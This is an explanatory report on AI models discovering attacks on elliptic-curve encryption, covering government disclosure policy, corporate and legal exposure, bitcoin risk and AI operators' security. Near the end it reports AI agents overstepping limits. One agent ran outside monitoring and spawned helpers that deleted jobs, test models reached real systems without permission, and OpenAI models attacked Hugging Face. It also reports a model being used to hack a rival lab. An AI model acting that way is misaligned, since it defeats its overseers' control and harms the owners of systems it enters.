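The best-known leak involving a software flaw that an agency had kept secret is that of EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. It could take control of a machine over a network without its user doing anything. Former officials told the Washington Post that the agency used the tool for more than five years. Some of them had worried about what would happen if it leaked.

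In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing stolen NSA tools. After learning of the theft, the agency warned Microsoft, which issued a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later the group published EternalBlue, a stolen tool that exploited the flaw Microsoft had patched. On 12 May the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. In June the NotPetya attack used it as one of several ways to spread, and caused damage that the White House put at $10 billion. The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

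The episode helped make the VEP's rules public. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) describes the charter as a response to demands for transparency that grew after the leak. Henderson's *Post-WannaCry, White House Clarifies Approach to Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) connects the charter with the ransomware.

Opponents of secrecy can point out that the agency failed to protect EternalBlue despite having the best reasons and resources to do so. But WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released a patch, so telling Microsoft about the flaw was not enough to protect people who were slow to install the patch. Supporters of secrecy can reasonably ask what would happen if someone published an attack on encryption that takes ten years to replace.

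In one respect, an attack on elliptic curves would also be easier to steal than EternalBlue, which was working software that thieves had to copy. A mathematical attack might fit into a few sentences, and an expert who learned the central idea could reconstruct the rest.

#### Does a company's mathematical discovery fit?

The VEP is poorly suited to the December findings. Its charter defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system or one of its components, which could include an elliptic curve in a web browser. However, the steps rely on a maker being able to repair the product once it knows about the flaw. P-256 has no such maker, and thousands of organisations would have to replace it.

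The process also controls only what the government does with its knowledge. If Anthropic finds an attack and reports it to the NSA, the board could decide that the government should keep it secret, but that decision would not prevent Anthropic from publishing. The government would need the company's agreement or some separate legal power to prevent publication. If the company shared the attack under a confidentiality agreement, the exemption for private partners might restrict the government's own ability to disclose it.

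The charter also has a separate reporting rule for cryptography. Anyone in government who discovers a flaw in a cryptographic function approved by the NSA must report it to the NSA, which is responsible for submitting it to the process. The agency with the greatest interest in using such a flaw therefore also prepares the case that the other agencies consider.

A version of the VEP for AI discoveries would need to include the company that made the discovery and give NIST its own seat. It would also need to consider years of migration rather than a single repair. Officials have not said whether the existing board reviewed the December findings.

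### Should the government control the research?

#### Time to migrate

Secrecy gives defenders time to replace weak encryption before attackers learn how to exploit it. NIST expects the full replacement to take 10 to 20 years, and a company cannot take back a published method if the replacement goes slowly.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the 2012 Turing Award, accepts much of this argument. Her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports closer coordination with security agencies and says researchers may need to hold back discoveries that threaten systems in use. But she distinguishes caution about publishing discoveries from slowing the research itself. A company can keep looking for weaknesses and still delay publishing them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which her article discloses,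 though the distinction does not depend on that interest.

Supporters of a pause can reply that research creates secrets for someone to steal. VandeHei reports that US intelligence officials fear China could take the companies' work and use it to break encryption. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state hackers. If so, a company that develops a rough idea into a working attack may end up doing that work for an adversary. The risk of theft is a good reason to isolate the work and limit who can see it, but a weaker reason to stop, because the companies have already made the most dangerous discovery and would have to protect it even if they stopped.

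#### Denying the attack to adversaries

Secrecy works only while other countries cannot find the same attack. Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies could do the research that Americans could not. He added, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that prominent companies and independent experts think controls would damage national security.

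The timing of the discovery gives them some support. According to the New York Times's sources, OpenAI reproduced most of Anthropic's result in November, when Anthropic had reportedly already paused. Anthropic's pause therefore did not keep the result from OpenAI, although OpenAI may have known where to look.

One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The difference of about a month doesn't measure how far China is from the attack, because American companies can keep improving their models in general during a pause in cryptography, and a Chinese company would still have to choose the right problem and devote enough computing power to it. But the 90-day estimate suggests that officials can't count on years of exclusive knowledge.

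Those who favour control reply that even a few months help, because browsers can replace their key agreement in that time and certificate authorities can begin to replace their keys. The government would then want to spend those months on migration. Stopping American research would not lengthen them, since a rival's progress does not depend on whether Anthropic continues its research.

#### Who should make the choice

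On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called codebreaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how companies conduct such work and who sees the results. Voters can remove a government's leaders, whereas company executives answer mainly to their investors. The government also knows which embassies, agents or weapons systems an attack would expose, and the executives do not.

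Altman's view also serves OpenAI's interests. If the government decides, OpenAI carries less of the blame for a bad decision, and a pause that includes its main American rivals harms it less than stopping alone. This self-interest does not make him wrong, but his support is little evidence of what a company would accept if its competitors carried on.

The main objection is that "the government" here means the NSA, which both protects and breaks codes. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, reports Soghoian's remark that one never knows whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge at the agency. Seeing every significant finding first would help the NSA repair weaknesses sooner, but it would also give the agency time to exploit them.

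Castro (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, raises the same problem in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*. He cites the Clipper chip, a government encryption design from 1993, and the NSA's role in the Dual_EC random-number generator. The computer scientist Matt Blaze was able to find a serious flaw in the Clipper chip because he was free to examine it.

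The NSA's best defence is that in December it warned the public sooner than the companies had expected and told organisations what to replace. A successful migration would reduce what the agency can read. Even Soghoian says the NSA has been the most useful source of technical information during the episode. But the agency could still read old recordings and the communications of organisations that are slow to migrate, so a public warning does not rule out intelligence use. A decision by several agencies, with a written record that Congress could examine, would deserve more trust than one by the NSA alone.

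#### Testing the replacements

A research pause comes at a particularly bad time for the new standards. In *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was surprised by the warning because the post-quantum algorithms are fairly new and have been analyzed far less than the ones they replace. Much of the world is about to depend on two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. If AI can find a serious flaw in either, users would be better off learning about it before they finish switching.

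The attack on HAWK that Anthropic published in July shows the benefit of testing schemes early and publicly. No production system used HAWK, so attackers gained almost nothing, and other designers could learn from the flaw.

A small team working with the NSA could continue to test the new standards, and it would protect the public if it found a flaw and reported it promptly. But if it found nothing, outsiders would have to trust that it had tested the standards properly, and foreign governments have little reason to accept the NSA's assurance.

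A pause could also make it harder to release models safely. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test codebreaking ability to find out what a model can do before customers get it. If a pause ended those tests, the companies might unknowingly release a model that could find an attack.

The arguments for control therefore support delaying publication much more strongly than halting research. The exception would be a company whose security is too weak to keep its results from a foreign state, and officials may know more than the public about how likely that is.

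### Three ways to disclose a weakness

The researchers could publish at once, publish after a fixed delay, or hand the finding to the government to hold for as long as it chooses.

| Who learns the method | Immediate publication | Fixed delay | Government custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The discoverer's government | At once | Usually at the start | At the start |
| Makers of browsers, servers and devices | At once | Selected makers early, the rest on the set date | Only those the government chooses |
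| Outside cryptographers | At once | Selected reviewers early, the rest on the set date | Only those with permission |
| Rival states and criminals | At once | On the set date, unless they find or steal it sooner | Never, unless they find or steal it |
| Ordinary users | At once | On the set date | Perhaps never |

Immediate publication works well for attacks that nobody can yet carry out. In 2005 a team led by the Chinese mathematician Xiaoyun Wang announced an attack on SHA-1, a hash function designed by the NSA. The attack required about 2^69 operations instead of the expected 2^80. Cryptographers checked and improved the work, and browser makers planned to remove the function. When researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI demonstrated the first full break in February 2017, Chrome had just stopped accepting website certificates that relied on SHA-1. The researchers announced the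 break immediately but waited 90 days before releasing the code.

If an attack were already practical, publishing it immediately would give criminals the method on the same day as the people trying to repair the damage. Rich companies would probably protect themselves first, while hospitals and small governments would stay exposed for years.

#### Choosing a fixed delay

Security researchers often give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. A 90-day period starting from the NSA's warning of 2 December would end on 2 March 2027, 13 days before Chrome stops trusting certificate authorities with P-256 keys. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) lists other dates that could guide a longer delay. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, aims to offer quantum-resistant certificates from early February, and Cloudflare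 plans to complete its move to quantum-resistant cryptography during 2027. Waiting until everyone has moved would delay publication until 2035 or later.

The chance that someone else finds the attack grows with the delay. If four laboratories each have a 5% chance of finding it in any month, as in the earlier example, the chance that at least one succeeds is 46% within three months and over 99% within two years. A delay of a few months can protect users while the fastest companies migrate, but a delay of many years would probably protect only those who found the attack and kept quiet.

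Partial warnings can shorten the delay too. In February 2017 researchers privately told the chipmaker Infineon that its chips were producing weak RSA keys. They announced the problem in October but held back the details for about two weeks. Bernstein and his colleague Tanja Lange used the announcement to reconstruct the central attack before the full paper appeared. The December warning contains far fewer clues, but many more people, with much better AI models, are looking for the answer.

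#### Custody without a date

A method can stay secret longest if the government controls it, and officials can consider intelligence that a company never sees. This option also depends most on officials' judgement. If they overestimate how long rivals will need to find the method, nobody outside government can correct them. Experts with security clearance may also be unable to discuss the problem with the engineers who have to solve it.

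The arrangement in early December was closest to custody, plus a public warning. The government and two companies knew about the weakness, some other companies had received briefings, and everyone else had general advice to migrate. Anthropic and OpenAI gave no date for publishing more.

The companies could reveal more without giving away the method. Naming the affected curves and giving a rough cost per key would let organisations decide what to replace first. These details would also give rivals a better idea of where to look, but press reports and Google's move against P-256 have already pointed them towards elliptic curves. The companies could deposit the full method with a few independent cryptographers and set a publication date, which they would bring forward if someone else found the method. They could also publish a hash of the paper now, so readers could later confirm that nobody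 had changed it.

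## What happens to companies' confidential information?

So far, AI codebreaking adds less risk for most companies than ordinary break-ins do. Companies whose secrets stay valuable for decades are at greater risk, because an adversary may already have recorded their encrypted data in transit and could decrypt it later. Companies that hold cryptocurrency are also at greater risk, because a thief who can forge a signature can take the money permanently.

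### How long a corporate secret matters

Someone who decrypts an old recording benefits only from the information that is still valuable. A stolen password is useless once its owner has changed it. A company's maximum bid for a rival matters a great deal until the deal is signed, and very little afterwards. But exposing a patient's diagnosis can do harm for the rest of their life.

| Secret | How long it matters | Harm from decrypting old recordings | Harm from a live attack or forged signature |
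|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords and access tokens | Until someone changes them | Small, unless they still work | Large, since an impostor can use them at once |
| Deal terms | Weeks or months | Small after the announcement | Large during negotiations |
| Source code | Years | Moderate, since old code may reveal flaws still in use | Large if customers install a forged update |
| Product designs | Until launch | Small after launch | Large before launch |
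| Manufacturing processes | Often decades | Large | Limited to what the company sends during the attack |
| Health and legal records | A lifetime or longer | Large | Limited to what the company sends during the attack |

In practice, passwords stay valid for longer than they should. Programs also log in to each other, using credentials that a developer may have set up years ago and that nobody wants to change for fear of breaking something.

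A forged software update can do the most damage, because it reaches a company's customers. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update from the US software company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The intruders had broken into the system that assembled the software, so SolarWinds signed the altered update itself. Someone who could forge the company's signature would not need to break in to get a valid one, but would still need a way to deliver the update.

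Recordings of a company's VPN traffic can be especially revealing, since the link between two offices may carry everything from payroll to design files. If the link switches to a new secret every eight hours and recovering each one costs $1 million, as in the earlier example, reading a day's traffic would cost $3 million and a year's about $1.1 billion. A state might pay to read the traffic from the day before its national champion bids on a $10 billion contract, but it would not pay to read the whole archive in the hope of finding something useful.

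### Who can replace weak cryptography

Large technology firms had a head start. Cloudflare had received a briefing, and Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which eight firms signed, came out within hours of the government's warning, so the other signatories probably knew the warning was coming. These firms also control their own servers, and some make the browsers and phones that connect to them.

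A small company can benefit from depending on its technology suppliers. A florist whose website sits behind Cloudflare may have hybrid key agreement without knowing it. But the florist has to wait for the makers of its card terminal and accounting program to update them. Owners of industrial equipment have a harder problem, because a controller may outlast the company that built it, and installing an update can mean stopping a production line.

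Banks have money and specialists, but they cannot upgrade their encryption alone. Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026) explains that banks must find the cryptography in other companies' products as well as their own, then coordinate upgrades with every institution they exchange data with. Meghji's *Is the U.S. Banking System Ready for a Post-Quantum Future?* (2026) argued in September that the hardest deadline for US banks came from foreign supervisors and SWIFT, the network that carries payment instructions between banks, rather than from Washington.

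Financial regulators were pressing for speed before the US warning. On 12 November, *Seven weeks to a quantum deadline* (Owens, 2026) reported that Australia's regulator had flagged an encryption overhaul with a year-end milestone. *Bank of England warns UK firms to act now on quantum security* (Clancy, 2026) described a similar message at an industry meeting in London. On 1 December Katharine Braddick, who heads the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, told a parliamentary committee that she was concerned about recent cryptographic research, and urged banks and insurers to make contingency plans. She was responding to Anthropic's published lattice papers, not the secret findings. The next day the Bank of England told chief executives to move to post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report summarised in Commerce Security Authority's *Post-Quantum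 Cryptography*.

#### What the surveys found

Most companies were still planning when the warning came. In July DigiCert (2026), which sells digital certificates, reported that 87% of organisations were planning, testing or implementing post-quantum cryptography (PQC). *87% of Organizations Are Pursuing PQC. Only 7% Have Deployed It* (2026) puts the sample at 1,001 decision-makers in the US, the UK and Australia, and reports that only 7% had quantum-safe or hybrid cryptography on more than half of their certificates. Even 7% looks high, because browsers do not yet accept post-quantum certificates from public websites. Those respondents must have meant certificates for internal use, or some of them were mistaken.

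Other surveys give conflicting pictures of how many organisations have an inventory of their cryptography. In January Entrust's *Digital Trust on a Deadline* (2026) reported that 38% of organisations worldwide were actively migrating, and that readiness had fallen over the year. According to Ponemon Sullivan Report's *The 2026 Global Study on Postquantum and Cryptographic Security Trends* (2026), which covers the same study, the share making an inventory or preparing to swap algorithms fell from 38% to 32%, while the share testing within their own systems rose from 10% to 21%. Yet about 75% of respondents to a survey by the security company Axiad said they kept a continuously updated inventory. Help Net Security's *Nearly half of enterprises have no one leading PQC migration* reported that nearly half of the organisations in that survey had nobody leading the migration, so many of those inventories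 may be less complete than their owners think.

Mid-sized organisations seem less prepared than average for quantum attacks. In a Keyfactor survey reported in ITPro's *Nearly half of enterprises aren't prepared for quantum cybersecurity threats*, 48% of all organisations said they were not ready, compared with 56% of mid-sized ones. A mid-sized company may have too many of its own systems to leave everything to a cloud provider and too few specialists to replace those systems. All of these surveys come from companies that sell migration products and so have a reason to emphasise how much work remains.

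Good figures for the cost to companies are scarce. The White House estimated in 2024 that migrating the US government's systems, excluding national security systems, would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. It warned that the estimate was very uncertain, partly because agencies had not finished their inventories.

### When weak encryption becomes a legal failure

#### Trade secrets

Companies can lose legal protection for a secret if they fail to guard it. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers only information whose owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, and the EU's trade-secrets directive of the same year requires "reasonable steps under the circumstances". Neither law specifies a type of encryption. Courts usually look at confidentiality agreements, passwords and limits on who can see a file.

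American judges have not demanded perfect security from companies. In 1969 two photographers flew over a DuPont plant under construction in Texas and took pictures that could have revealed a secret way of making methanol. A federal appeals court ruled the next year that DuPont did not have to build a costly roof over the unfinished plant to keep its legal protection. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), Judge Richard Posner weighed the cost of extra precautions against their benefit.

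On that reasoning, a company would not have to scrap working machinery because outside experts suspect that an elliptic curve used in its encryption is weak, if officials have not identified that curve as a problem. The company would have a weaker excuse for sending details of its most valuable process over a connection with older encryption if a free software update would have added ML-KEM, a key-exchange method designed to resist quantum computers.

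The argument that knowingly using weak encryption rules out trade secret protection is most likely to arise in a case that doesn't involve codebreaking. Suppose an engineer copies a company's designs and takes them to a competitor. The competitor's lawyers could argue that the designs were never trade secrets, because the company had been sending them around the world under encryption it knew to be weak. A court might not be persuaded, since the weak encryption did not help the engineer. But if the argument succeeded, the company would lose its trade secret claim against the engineer as well as against any codebreaker.

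A company would find it difficult to sue a codebreaker who stole its secrets. US law treats electronic espionage as an improper way to acquire a trade secret, but the owner first has to discover the theft. If a foreign agency decrypts a formula and tells few people, the formula can remain a trade secret because it is still not generally known. If the agency publishes the formula, it stops being a trade secret, and the owner can only seek compensation from whoever took it.

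#### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to have security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the "state of the art", the cost and the possible harm to people. In 2023, after hackers stole data about millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's highest court ruled that a breach does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. The court also ruled that the organisation has to prove its security was appropriate.

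A company that still used P-256 in early December 2026 could say in its defence that NIST's timetable allowed its use until 2035 and that the UK's NCSC had not changed its dates. NIST is reviewing that timetable, so this defence may not last. The UK's data-protection regulator also tells organisations to reassess their encryption regularly, so relying on a decision from several years ago is risky.

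Under EU guidance, organisations should migrate high-risk uses to post-quantum cryptography by 2030 and medium-risk uses by 2035, according to Entrust's *2026 Global State of Post-Quantum and Cryptographic Security Trends* (2026). Missing either date would not automatically breach the GDPR, but a regulator could use it as evidence that a company had fallen behind the state of the art.

EU rules from 2024 require banks and other financial firms to plan to change their cryptography where necessary in response to developments in codebreaking. Firms that cannot change it must adopt other protective measures. In the United States, health organisations generally do not have to tell patients about a theft of encrypted data if the encryption meets federal guidance based on NIST standards. If NIST withdrew an encryption method, a hospital could lose that exemption for later thefts without changing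 anything on its computers.

Companies could also have to report old thefts of encrypted data. European data-protection authorities advise that a company that did not report such a loss must reconsider if, for example, someone later finds a flaw in the encryption software. A flaw in the underlying mathematics would presumably count too. An attack on elliptic curves would still leave many stolen backups safe, because they are encrypted with AES. It would expose them only if an elliptic-curve key protected the AES key.

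A company would find it very hard to defend its continued use of a cryptographic method once someone had published a practical attack on it or the relevant standards body had disallowed it. Before then, much depends on what the data is and how cheaply the company could protect it. Showing that other companies were also slow to act may not excuse the delay. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios to receive weather warnings, although few other owners supplied them. That was a negligence case, but a court could apply similar reasoning to a company that ignored a cheap fix for a known weakness.

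### Cryptocurrency

Bitcoin's ledger is public, so it relies on digital signatures rather than encryption to protect the money. Owners spend coins by signing a payment with a private key for the curve secp256k1. Anyone who calculated that key could sign payments that would be indistinguishable from the owner's. Bitcoin has no operator who could freeze an account or reverse a forged payment, as a bank could.

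The danger to a particular coin depends on whether its public key is visible. Many addresses contain only a hash of the key, and the owner reveals the key when spending. But coins from bitcoin's earliest days, including most of those attributed to its anonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, have public keys that anyone can read in the ledger. The keys are also visible for coins at addresses whose owners have spent from them before, and for coins at addresses in a newer format introduced in 2021. Chaincode Labs, a bitcoin research centre, estimated in 2025 that between 20% and 50% of all bitcoin was vulnerable in this way to a quantum computer. An attack on the same curve with conventional computers would threaten the same coins.

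The cost of breaking a key would determine which coins were worth stealing. Satoshi's coins are mostly in lots of 50. At $48,000 a coin, each lot is worth $2.4 million, which would repay an attack costing $1 million but not one costing $10 million. A thief who sold many lots would push the price down.

The speed of an attack matters for coins whose public keys are still hidden. When the owner spends them, the key becomes visible for roughly ten minutes or longer before the payment enters the ledger. An attack that takes a minute would let a thief send the coins elsewhere first by offering a higher fee, but one that takes a month would be too slow.

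#### An upgrade without anyone in charge

Geoff Kendrick of the bank Standard Chartered wrote on 4 December that bitcoin's decentralised governance makes an upgrade harder to coordinate than on most rival networks. The last upgrade took three years, as Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) reported. Even after developers agree on new signatures, each owner has to move their coins to a new address. Researchers at the University of Kent calculated in 2024 that moving all the coins would take at least 76 days if the network did nothing else.

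Owners who have died or lost their keys will never move their coins. The network could leave those coins for the first person able to break the keys, or it could stop accepting old signatures and freeze them. Freezing would also take money from living owners who missed the deadline. In 2025 the developer Jameson Lopp and others proposed that the freeze begin about five years after new signatures become available. Michael Saylor, whose company Strategy holds a large amount of bitcoin, said in December that he expected the network to phase out vulnerable signatures.

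Nobody has publicly shown an attack on bitcoin. Cameron Winklevoss, who co-founded the exchange Gemini, correctly objected that P-256 was "NOT the elliptic curve used in Bitcoin". But bitcoin's curve, secp256k1, is the same size, so bitcoin would also be vulnerable if the undisclosed attack works on every 256-bit curve.

#### The market fall of December 2026

Investors sold bitcoin before finding out. Its price fell by nearly a third between the morning of 3 December and its low on 5 December, then recovered more than a third of that loss by 7 December. The starting price in the table comes from *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 on AI cryptography fears*, and the final price from International Business Times' *Bitcoin Plunged as AI Threat Sparked Crypto Sell-Off* (2026).

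| Date | Bitcoin price |
|---|---|
| 3 December, morning | About $59,500 |
| 3 December, low | $50,926 |
| 4 December, 18:35 GMT | $49,581 |
| 5 December, low | $40,906.74 |
| 7 December | Above $48,000 |

James Butterfill, head of research at the investment firm CoinShares, attributed the selling on 3 December "in significant part" to the NSA's warning. Borrowed money made the fall worse. Exchanges closed more than $2.2 billion of customers' positions within 24 hours, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026). An analyst quoted in The Korea Times' *Bitcoin falls below $50,000 for first time since 2024* (2026) also blamed expectations about US interest rates.

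On 4 December the investor Martin Shkreli added to the confusion by writing, falsely, that OpenAI had proved that ordinary computers could efficiently solve anything a quantum computer could. OpenAI denied it that evening, but the price kept falling.

Bitcoin had also been falling for weeks before the warning. It was at roughly $82,000 on 4 November, according to Inquisitr, so more than half of the decline to $41,000 came before 3 December. *Bitcoin nears three-year low as AI encryption fears grow* (Cabral, 2026) dates the downward trend to a $6.3 billion breach at the exchange Binance in October.

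In *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse*, Tangermann (2026) quotes the analyst Gautam Chhugani, who called bitcoin's price a "prediction market" on whether its developers would upgrade in time. The price is a poor guide to that probability because so many other things affect it. But it does show that companies holding bitcoin can lose a lot of money from fear of an attack that nobody has demonstrated.

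### Is ordinary intrusion still the bigger risk?

Thieves have stolen large sums of cryptocurrency without breaking the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects it. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit by tampering with the web page its staff used to approve transfers. The staff thought they were approving a routine payment, and their signatures were genuine. The FBI blamed North Korea.

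Other companies lose secrets in equally ordinary ways. In 2025 criminals bribed customer-support workers outside the United States to copy data about nearly 70,000 customers of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which put the likely cost at $180 million to $400 million. The same year the UK's data-protection regulator fined Advanced, a software supplier to the National Health Service, £3.07 million after hackers got in through an account that did not require a second proof of identity. Stronger encryption would not have helped in either case, because the thieves got the data through accounts that were allowed to read it.

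AI is making this kind of theft faster too. The Bank of England and two other UK financial regulators warned in November that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026). A company that moved staff from fixing known flaws to replacing P-256 could easily make itself less safe. Turning on hybrid key agreement in software that already supports it takes much less work, so most companies can do that without neglecting those fixes.

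Breach statistics do not count the decryption of recorded traffic. Such decryption leaves no trace, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that it has never happened. It is better evidence that criminals have not done it, because they tend to reveal themselves by demanding a ransom or spending the money.

A rival state may find it cheaper to recover a few keys from recorded traffic than to break into a company with well-protected computers, such as a maker of advanced chips. Such a company has good reason to replace its encryption early, especially if it shares process designs with overseas factories and expects the designs to stay valuable for decades.

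## What power do AI operators hold over other people's secrets?

An AI operator can hold an undisclosed attack on encryption, a model that can find more attacks, and the readable text that customers send it. The attack and the model give it influence, but it could use them to read people's messages only if it also intercepted the traffic. It already has its customers' text, which exposes most people and companies more than the attack or the model does.

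### An undisclosed attack

According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and the officials they consult are gaining a "private holding": knowledge of the weak points in internet encryption. That knowledge lets the companies protect their own systems early and influence when everyone else finds out. It gives them much less power to read messages, because they have not spent years recording foreign traffic as intelligence agencies have. Intercepting that traffic now would break US wiretapping law and could drive away their customers.

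An employee may have different incentives. Someone who learned of the finding in November could have made a fortune by betting against bitcoin before its December fall. A foreign intelligence service might pay for even a rough description of the method. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, but they do not say how many people know the methods. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called it "critical" that the companies act responsibly, as they had promised in an agreement with the White House, according to Caputo and colleagues. The remarks they quote mention no inspections or penalties.

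An attack is also harder to guard than a model because it is much smaller. Suppose a model takes up one terabyte and the operator's network limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second. Copying the model would take more than 11 days, which gives the operator time to notice. Copying a 50-kilobyte description of an attack would take a twentieth of a second. The research institute RAND considers "algorithmic insights", the secret methods that companies use to build models, harder to protect than the models themselves because they are spread so widely. It lists 44 ways an attacker might obtain these insights. But an attack that only a dozen people know should be easier to contain than a training method that hundreds use every day.

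Monitoring AI agents creates a further difficulty, because if an agent finds an attack on encryption, the records of its work may contain the attack. Anthropic uses AI models to check records of what its internal agents do, and researchers review about 50 suspicious cases a week, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of the same name. Keeping no records is also dangerous. The post describes an agent that worked outside the monitoring system on a sensitive computing cluster and started helper agents, one of which deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but cannot confirm it because it has no record.

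### The model that can find more

A model's weights are the numbers that determine what it can do. A thief who copied them could run the model without safeguards or supervision and repeat the search for attacks. The HAWK attack cost only about $100,000 in model use.

RAND's framework for protecting model weights has five security levels and covers 38 routes of attack, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. On 4 December the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, which should keep out criminal groups but not skilled hackers working for a government. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic objected that RAND made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

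The objection may affect the exact rating, but Anthropic had already conceded the main point in its August report, where it said its protections were not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or states using chains of unknown software flaws. It added that no frontier developer met that standard. The report lists ten controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing data. Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of them, so outsiders cannot tell how well those six work.

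Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, wants both companies to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access. Mehta notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) that these steps could slow the development of new models. A company racing its competitors therefore has a reason to put them off. Constantin reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026) that both companies have recruited from US intelligence agencies to defend against foreign spies.

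#### Using a model without stealing it

An attacker may be able to use a model without stealing its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, the model that attacked HAWK, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and the contractors took no weights or customer data. Two weeks is much longer than the 60 hours the HAWK project took, although the amount of computing needed for such a project would probably have attracted attention.

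In September three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). The break-in doesn't show that someone could steal a frontier model, but the researchers had far fewer resources than a state.

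Operators can also lose control of a model during their own tests. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems without permission. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that the company was testing the models without their usual cyber safeguards, and that an outside firm's misconfigured test environment had let them reach the internet. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face that month, Hugging Face announced the intrusion days before OpenAI identified its models as the cause.

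#### Copies and open-weight models

Competitors can reproduce some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and the FBI say Chinese companies are doing this to American models. To make copying harder, Anthropic replaces some of the reasoning its models show with shorter paraphrases. In the company's tests, this reduced what a copy learned about coding and hacking, but Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately trying to get round them.

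An AI operator loses exclusive control of an ability once open-weight models match it, but it is unclear how far behind those models are. The blog post on Anthropic's report rates GLM-5.3 as equal to Claude Mythos 5. However, GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, broke fewer than half as many unfamiliar schemes as Mythos 5 in July's codebreaking benchmark.

Operators can renew their lead by keeping a stronger model to themselves. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a stronger model, "Model 2", in August and did not plan to release it. Such a model may give its owner a few months to find attacks that nobody else can find.

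### Customers' readable text

TLS cannot hide a prompt from the operator, because a language model needs unencrypted text to convert into numbers that represent its meaning. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate on data without decrypting it, but it is far too slow for large language models.

Operators usually encrypt stored conversations too. OpenAI (2026) promises business customers AES-256 for stored data and TLS 1.2 or later for connections. Customers who want post-quantum key agreement need to make sure their software uses TLS 1.3. Encrypting stored data protects it from someone who steals a disk, but not from the operator or a court that orders the operator to produce it, unless only the customer has the keys.

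#### The New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep chatbot output that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, so the order overrode the choices of very many people who were not involved in the case. It did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or business customers whose agreements prevented OpenAI from storing their data.

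After 26 September 2025, OpenAI no longer had to keep new chats, except those from accounts the newspaper had flagged, but it still had to keep the chats it had already saved. In November Wang ordered it to give the news organisations suing it 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI argued that more than 99.99% of them were irrelevant, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. A protective order limits who can see the conversations. Removing names gives only partial protection, because people tell chatbots about their jobs, families and illnesses, and language models are good at connecting such details to a person.

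#### Warrants

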